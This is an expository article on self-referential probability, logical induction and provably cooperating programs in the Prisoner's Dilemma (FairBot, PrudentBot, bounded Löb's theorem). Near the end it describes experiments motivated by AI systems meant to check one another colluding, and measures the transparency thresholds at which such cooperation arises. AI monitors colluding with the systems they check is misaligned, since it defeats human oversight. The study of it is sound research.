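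Suppose a sentence H means "the system assigns H a probability below 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that and so of H, and P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that H is false, and P(H) would be 0. So P(H) must be 0.3. The system is certain that P(H) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower interval around 0.3, but it is uncertain whether P(H) is below 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to "P(H) is below 0.3", because that is equivalent to H, and 0.7 to "P(H) is 0.3 or more". Christiano was happy to accept this limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers in a computer either.

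The remaining step is to prove that such a P exists. An arbitrary coherent function may assign the wrong probabilities to statements about itself, because the symbol P may stand for some other function in the worlds to which it gives weight. For each coherent P, let f(P) be the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b about P. These functions may still assign the wrong probabilities to statements about themselves, so the proof needs a P that belongs to its own f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if three conditions hold.

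First, f(P) must never be empty. One can always construct a member by taking a world that satisfies the axioms, letting the symbol P stand for the actual function P there, and putting all the weight on that world. Second, any mixture of two functions in f(P) must also be in f(P), which holds because both are certain of the same statements. Third, if P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, and functions Q₁ in f(P₁), Q₂ in f(P₂) and so on approach Q, then Q must be in f(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onwards. From there on each Qₙ is certain of the corresponding statement, and so is Q. This step would fail if the bounds used ≤ instead of <, because 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on are all outside the interval from 0 to 0.3, but their limit is inside it.

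### What the result leaves out

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to compute one. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he wrote that the Löbian obstacle would stand until someone had a computable version and a worked-out self-modifying agent that used it. The tiling paper, later that year, still had no agents based on the principle. Fallenstein tried to build a decision-making agent on it and ran into problems related to the 5-and-10 problem. Such an agent compares actions by estimating what would probably follow from each, but it gives probability 0 to the actions it won't take, and the principle puts almost no constraint on what it expects to follow from those.

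MIRI's researchers found further limits over the next few years. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes one that arises from the sentence G. The system is certain that P(G) is below 1 and, for each whole number n, that P(G) is above 1 − 1/n. The gap between P(G) and 1 must therefore be positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. That can happen only in nonstandard worlds, where the "whole numbers" include infinitely large ones, so the system assigns probability zero to the whole numbers being just the ordinary ones. Herreshoff's theories, which imply that ZFC is inconsistent, have a similar defect.

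The argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate alternatives add up as they would for finitely many. Most mathematicians take this rule for granted. Without it, the system can be certain that some n satisfies a condition while giving each n probability zero of satisfying it, as in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The same post constructs a measure that isn't countably additive, assigns all its probability to the ordinary numbers, and still obeys a version of the reflection principle.

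The system is also limited in what it can believe about its own reliability. An outsider can state and prove that P satisfies the reflection principle, but the system itself might not believe it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system can't assign any positive probability to both being coherent and obeying an internal form of the principle. The researchers had hoped that a system with some initial confidence in its own reflection principle could gain more by repeated updating, but the proof ruled this out. A commenter asked whether an internal principle with a small margin of error would still be possible. It is possible for one sentence at a time, but Christiano thought a liar-like sentence would probably rule out a version covering all sentences at once.

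Christiano's logic also fails the button test. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the proof is similar to the one for agents that use reflective oracles. Each agent presses the button only if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later one presses it were below 1. Then the probability that an agent after 5 presses it would also be below 1, so agent 5 would press it, which contradicts the assumption. To be consistent, every agent must therefore be certain that the button gets pressed, even if none of them presses it.

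One commenter found this paradox hard to take seriously, because an endless chain of agents is unlikely and many ways of reasoning break down in infinite problems. Fallenstein had suggested allowing only goals in which very late actions make very little difference. That might remove the paradox, but it would also exclude the goal of keeping civilisation going indefinitely, if an agent values that far more than keeping it going for any finite time.

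### How logicians received it

The paper showed that a language can contain a nearly accurate account of its own probabilities, which is a striking result. MIRI advertised it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The second description is too strong, because a function that gives probability 1 to a false sentence doesn't define truth. The system gives probability 1 to G, the sentence that G's own probability is below 1, so G is false. Early readers, including the mathematician John Baez, took the result seriously. One noticed that a missing symbol had made the main theorem trivial as stated, although the proof established the intended version. In October 2013 Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic series, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

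Philosophers were working on the same puzzle for reasons unrelated to AI. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives an example with the same structure as H. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she gets the promotion exactly when her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half.

In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) describes the MIRI result as showing that probability theory is consistent with an approximate form of introspection. She also objects that P badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. For example, the system is certain that P(G) is below 1 − 1/n for some n, but for every particular n it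 assigns probability zero to P(G) being below 1 − 1/n.

Her solution extends Kripke's theory of truth and gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. She restates introspection with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that φ has at least a certain probability, the system is certain of that. Paradoxical sentences no longer cause a contradiction, because neither they nor their negations count as true. But some laws of probability fail. For instance, "L or not L" doesn't get probability 1 when L is the liar sentence. Christiano and his co-authors kept the laws and gave up exact self-knowledge. Which approach is better depends on the purpose, and an agent that has to weigh up outcomes has more use for ordinary probabilities than for exact introspection.

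*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) cites the MIRI paper, still as an unpublished manuscript, for the result that even a minimal set of axioms for self-applicable probability becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that whatever has probability 1 is certain to have probability 1. Their minimal system requires only finite additivity, and all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers. Adding countable additivity produces a system that proves some number has a property but also proves that each particular number lacks it, which Cieśliński and colleagues consider "almost as bad as full inconsistency". Their systems differ from MIRI's, but the lesson about countable additivity is the same.

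### Learning about mathematics from examples

A coherent system must be logically omniscient. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the system must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. MIRI's other line of work on probability in 2013 dealt with logical uncertainty in reasoners that aren't logically omniscient.

Ideally, such a reasoner would learn from examples, growing more confident in a conjecture after checking it for millions of numbers. The July workshop's negative result about Π1 and Π2 sentences shows that this kind of learning has a drawback. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up the result in a report that MIRI released 17 months later. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the result assumes some plausible coherence conditions, and the problem can affect even short Π2 sentences. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, since it states that for every number there is a larger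 pair of twin primes.

A computable reasoner that becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence can't avoid giving low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. If a Π2 sentence "for every x there is a suitable y" is false, then some particular x has no suitable y. This can be stated as a true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it, and the probability of the false Π2 sentence falls to zero. If the probabilities of all true Π2 sentences stayed above 1%, a program could tell the true ones from the false ones by tracking where their probabilities settle. But by a classical theorem, no computable procedure can do this, even if it may change its verdict on each sentence finitely many times. So some true Π2 sentence ends up at or below 1%, and the same holds for any other positive threshold.

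The December workshop took up the opposite task of applying a known statistic to a single case. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) lists four properties the participants wanted in a prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with. The prior should be computable and quick to update, and its probabilities should converge as the reasoner considers more sentences. Any sentence of length ℓ that logic doesn't refute should get a probability of at least 2^−ℓ. Finally, if the reasoner learns that 90% of a series of statements are true, it should give each of them a probability of about 0.9 unless it has a reason to do otherwise.

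The best candidate was Demski's prior. It draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and accepts each as true unless it contradicts or follows from those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that it comes out true. This meets the second and third wishes, but Christiano noticed that it fails the fourth. Suppose the axioms say nothing about a property Q, and the reasoner learns that Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. The process in effect flips a fair coin for each number. After about 2 × 10^99 flips it has used up all the permitted failures, so it must make Q true of every remaining number. If it took the numbers in a random order, each would have a 20% chance of a coin flip and an 80% chance of Q being true automatically, which gives the right probability of 0.9. But numbers with short descriptions tend to come first, so they get a probability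 of about 0.5. This includes seemingly arbitrary numbers, such as the last 100 digits of the whole part of 7^7^7^7 × π, because that formula is short.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that the mistake was in the write-up, not the prior, and gave an example with three statements, a, b and c, exactly one of which is true. Before the reasoner learns this, all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. Learning it eliminates five, and a is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability is 1/3. If one instead chooses truth values in sequence, a fair coin flip decides a, so its probability is 1/2, and b and c get 1/4 each. The commenter thought Hahn had used the second method and called it conditioning.

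Hahn admitted to having written in a hurry, but answered that Demski's process draws from all sentences, including "exactly one of a, b and c is true". If the process settles a first, then that sentence, then b and c, a is true in half of the cases where it accepts the sentence. Correct conditioning on this prior therefore gives a probability of 1/2 for a. The commenter was right about a prior over the three statements alone, but Demski's prior has the fault that Hahn described.

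Demski separately objected that the process can also draw general rules, such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", which would push the probabilities towards 0.9. This helps when the truth follows a simple pattern, but the discussion ended with an admission that, for a sequence with no pattern, the simpler cases might still get closer to 0.5. The workshop's most promising repair was to condition instead on the statement that a sentence drawn by the prior's own length-weighted sampling process is true 90% of the time, but this required building that process into the language. Sam Eisenstat later found a variant of Demski's prior that, according to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, converges to a coherent distribution and resists manipulation by someone who chooses which proofs to reveal to it.

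### Logical induction

The largest advance on these questions came three years after the workshops. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in the statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Prices change daily as a slow process proves more theorems. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

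Many of the properties that MIRI wanted follow from this one condition. If the late digits of π are too hard to predict, a trader could profit from any lasting price for "the nth digit is a 7" other than 10 cents, so the price approaches 10 cents. Similarly, if 90% of the statements in a series are true but it is too hard to predict which ones, each gets a probability near 0.9 late in the series. The probabilities also become coherent in the limit.

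The market also handles self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that for a series of sentences like H, each stating that its own price on day n is below some value p, the prices converge on p. If p is 0.3, a price well below 30 cents would make the sentence true and its shares underpriced, while a price well above 30 cents would make the sentence false and its shares worthless. This resembles the 2013 result, but Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces the prices, which Christiano's existence proof could not provide. Their reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is part of what a self-modifying agent needs.

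Logical induction avoids the dilemma without overturning the Sawin–Demski result, because a logical inductor never becomes fully certain of a statement that has no proof, even a true Π1 sentence with millions of confirmed examples. It only partly meets the 90% goal, because its guarantees apply to the long run of an infinite series and barely constrain the probability of any single early member.

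Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the known bounds on how fast its beliefs improve are poor. It also makes no decisions, not even about which questions to think about next, so it describes how the agents MIRI had in mind could form beliefs but not how they should choose actions.

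## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem keeps a proof-based agent from trusting an equal, but it also lets two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player could gain by switching alone.

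In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport still argued for cooperation, on the grounds that two perfectly rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". It requires each player to know how the other reasons, which is hard for people but easier for programs, since a program can take its opponent's source code as input.

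The economists J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form, in which players submit programs instead of moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because if either player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 2.

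This kind of cooperation is brittle. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code or has been translated into another programming language. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but it would cover only the ones the programmer had thought of.

### FairBot

At the April 2013 workshop, LaVictoire and others developed a framework in which programs search for proofs about their opponents instead of comparing code. Its basic program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

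It isn't obvious whether two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, so mutual defection looks at least as plausible as mutual cooperation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

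In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be the same sentence with the two exchanged. PA can read off from the programs that □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each half, so PA also proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". Since the proofs exist, both programs find them and cooperate.

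A self-modifying agent ran into trouble because it needed □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true) for every act of its successor, including disastrous ones. FairBot needs it for only one sentence, which the programs make true by acting on its proof.

The argument works even if the two programs have different code, are written in different languages, or use formal systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the true axiom that PA is consistent, because the reasoning above works in both systems.

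No opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA proves only true statements, so FairBot never gets 0. An opponent that defects therefore gets 1, while one that cooperates gets at most 2. Two FairBots already get 2 each, so they are in program equilibrium.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 points when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, which would give the virus a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The virus is therefore effectively a CooperateBot, and the host would "cooperate" by going out and infecting friends, which nobody feels obliged to do. Many things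 in the world fit the description of a CooperateBot, and in most such cases people defect without qualms.

A program can't correct this by looking only at how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that a program X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. But PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so X must treat the two alike. PrudentBot therefore checks how the opponent treats a third program, DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates only if

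- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second check needs this stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it would have to prove its own consistency to rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

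FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second check, and the first check then leads to the same Löbian loop as between two FairBots, so PrudentBot cooperates with both. It defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second check, and against DefectBot, which fails the first. The table shows the points that the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
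|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does as well as any program in the table.

PrudentBots might still disappear from an evolving population. FairBots earn as much as PrudentBots when only those two are present, so FairBots could replace them by chance. CooperateBots could then spread among the FairBots in the same way, and DefectBots could move in to exploit the CooperateBots.

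The payoffs make this decline less likely than it sounds. While any PrudentBots remain, CooperateBots earn less than everyone else. In a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots, a rare DefectBot does better than the others only if more than half of them are CooperateBots. As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots decline relative to FairBots, which earn 1 against a defector instead of 0. Once the CooperateBots are gone, FairBots earn more than DefectBots because they get an extra point when they meet each other. Defection takes over only if chance has removed the FairBots too, which is a real risk in a small population but not in a large one.

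### Why no program is best

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose choices depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. CliqueBot isn't one, because it treats two programs that behave identically as different if their code differs. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote a program that calculates the outcome between any two modal agents without searching for proofs.

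No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The same holds among modal agents, because if two of them ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. One such agent is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot and PrudentBot gets 1.

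Ranking programs by their results against modal agents would also miss some weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can therefore exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. But that program isn't modal, and against modal opponents JustBot does exactly as well as FairBot.

Some opponents are too hard to predict. Barasz and colleagues define a series of programs, WaitFairBot, whose cooperation can be proved only in increasingly strong systems (PA+1, then PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on). They state, without giving the full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the later programs in the series.

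They still thought PrudentBot was good enough for the opponents one should expect, since a TrollBot or JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They were more cautious about what the results imply for real agents. They had shown that this kind of cooperation was possible, but they wrote that the perfectly reliable exchange of source code was artificial and that even versions with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long computations.

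### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with the right parameters all their theorems would hold for real programs. A shorter account, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, appeared at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2014. Two years later, Critch treated the question of whether the results hold for limited proof searches as open and gave a proof, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in revised form in 2019.

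Critch's FairBot_k searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is tiny, two copies defect because no such proof is short enough. Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough. This works because a single general proof of fixed length can cover all values of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write k down, and even 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits. Löb's argument also requires the system to verify its own proofs, which makes them longer, but as long as the added length isn't too great, the total eventually falls below k as k grows.

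The theorem also covers two different programs with different limits on proof length. It applies if each program provably cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that the other does, and if the permitted proof length grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

Critch's argument had two gaps. He expected the work of verifying a proof to grow in proportion to the proof's length, but didn't prove it. The second gap comes up in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), which refers to a "repaired cooperation argument" and to an "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. This probably concerns a step where Critch assumes that the permitted proof length eventually exceeds the lengths his proof needs, and then uses that fact inside the formal system. Such a comparison can be true for all large k even if the system can't prove it.

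*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes both gaps for one specific system. It proves a version of the theorem, and the cooperation of two bounded FairBots, in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It shows that the overhead grows at most as the 16th power of a proof's length, whereas Critch had it growing in proportion to the length. That bound is enough because these proofs are so short compared with k.

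Neither result specifies how large k must be. The 16th power of log₂ k doesn't fall below k until k has 33 digits, even ignoring all the constants in the bound, though the true threshold may be far smaller. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of □φ → φ, and suggests starting with a computer search for the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a specific k that is large enough, but the search would still take a lot of computation because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

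### Running the opponent instead

Caspar Oesterheld and others have developed an alternative that needs no proofs, in which a program runs its opponent's code and responds to what the opponent does. If both programs always do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. To prevent this, each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything.

A program can cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise copy what its simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. With ε at 1%, this takes 99 nested simulations on average. But the program also cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, so it is slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. With the payoffs above, full cooperation is still the opponent's best response whenever ε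 is below one half.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since characterised the equilibria that programs of this type can reach. According to Levine, proponents consider simulation more robust and "less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem. It is also easier to program. An agent that can neither prove nor simulate what its opponent will do might instead use degrees of confidence, for which Levine suggests logical induction.

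### Open match-ups

In *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell collected open problems about bounded programs. Their name for the bounded version of FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other for the same reason that two DupocBots cooperate. One open problem was what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot.

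Duclaux and colleagues answered it with a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other. In their proof system, the same exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. DupocBot defects because no proof that CupodBot cooperates is short enough. The result depends on the proof system treating the names of the two actions symmetrically, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to do so.

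They also corrected an example from 2022. DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, was supposed to cooperate with CooperateBot, but for large k it defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is automatically true. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead it to defect, and by Löb's theorem it does.

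The formalisation is about 159,000 lines of Lean, and AI agents wrote most of them in about two months. Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself, and the Lean proofs settle 69 of them. The other nine depend on how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs of up to n characters reaches a contradiction. The system can always show this by checking every case, but nobody knows whether a proof of roughly n characters exists.

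The same question arises for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version makes both of its checks in one system with one length limit, whereas the original used PA+1 for the second. In that second check, which confirms that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the bounded version may have to prove within k characters that another search of length k fails. If no such short proof exists, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other. The 2014 assurance that all the theorems would carry over may therefore hold only if the bounded PrudentBot also uses a stronger system for its second check.

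### When programs see only part of each other

Even if the proofs are short enough, players can rarely read each other's source code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial information doesn't help if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. The possible outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on a few known cases has this weakness, since the program can behave well on those cases and defect everywhere else.

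The experiments on the range between no information and full access used eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents against simple test programs. The motive was a concern that AI systems meant to check one another could collude instead. Mutual cooperation in the game represents that collusion. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1.

In a baseline with full access to code, they started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs and let the shares of the more successful programs grow. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot. This supports the view that defectors can't easily take over a population that contains FairBots. It only partly tests the drift argument, because PrudentBot was absent and the model left out chance events. When they added two "troll"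 programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

In the main experiment, each program received a probability for each possible opponent, with more weight on programs similar to its actual opponent. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was at least a set threshold, called its "caution". One version measured similarity by how the programs behave and another by how much their code differs. Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed, and it ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

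For each of six caution levels, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. It remained an equilibrium at every higher level of transparency.

| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift to cooperation was abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

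Cooperation therefore doesn't require complete access to source code, which answers part of the objection. The exact thresholds are less informative, because they come from eight programs, none designed to look like DupocBot while defecting. The thresholds also assume that the short consistency proofs don't exist. If those proofs do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.
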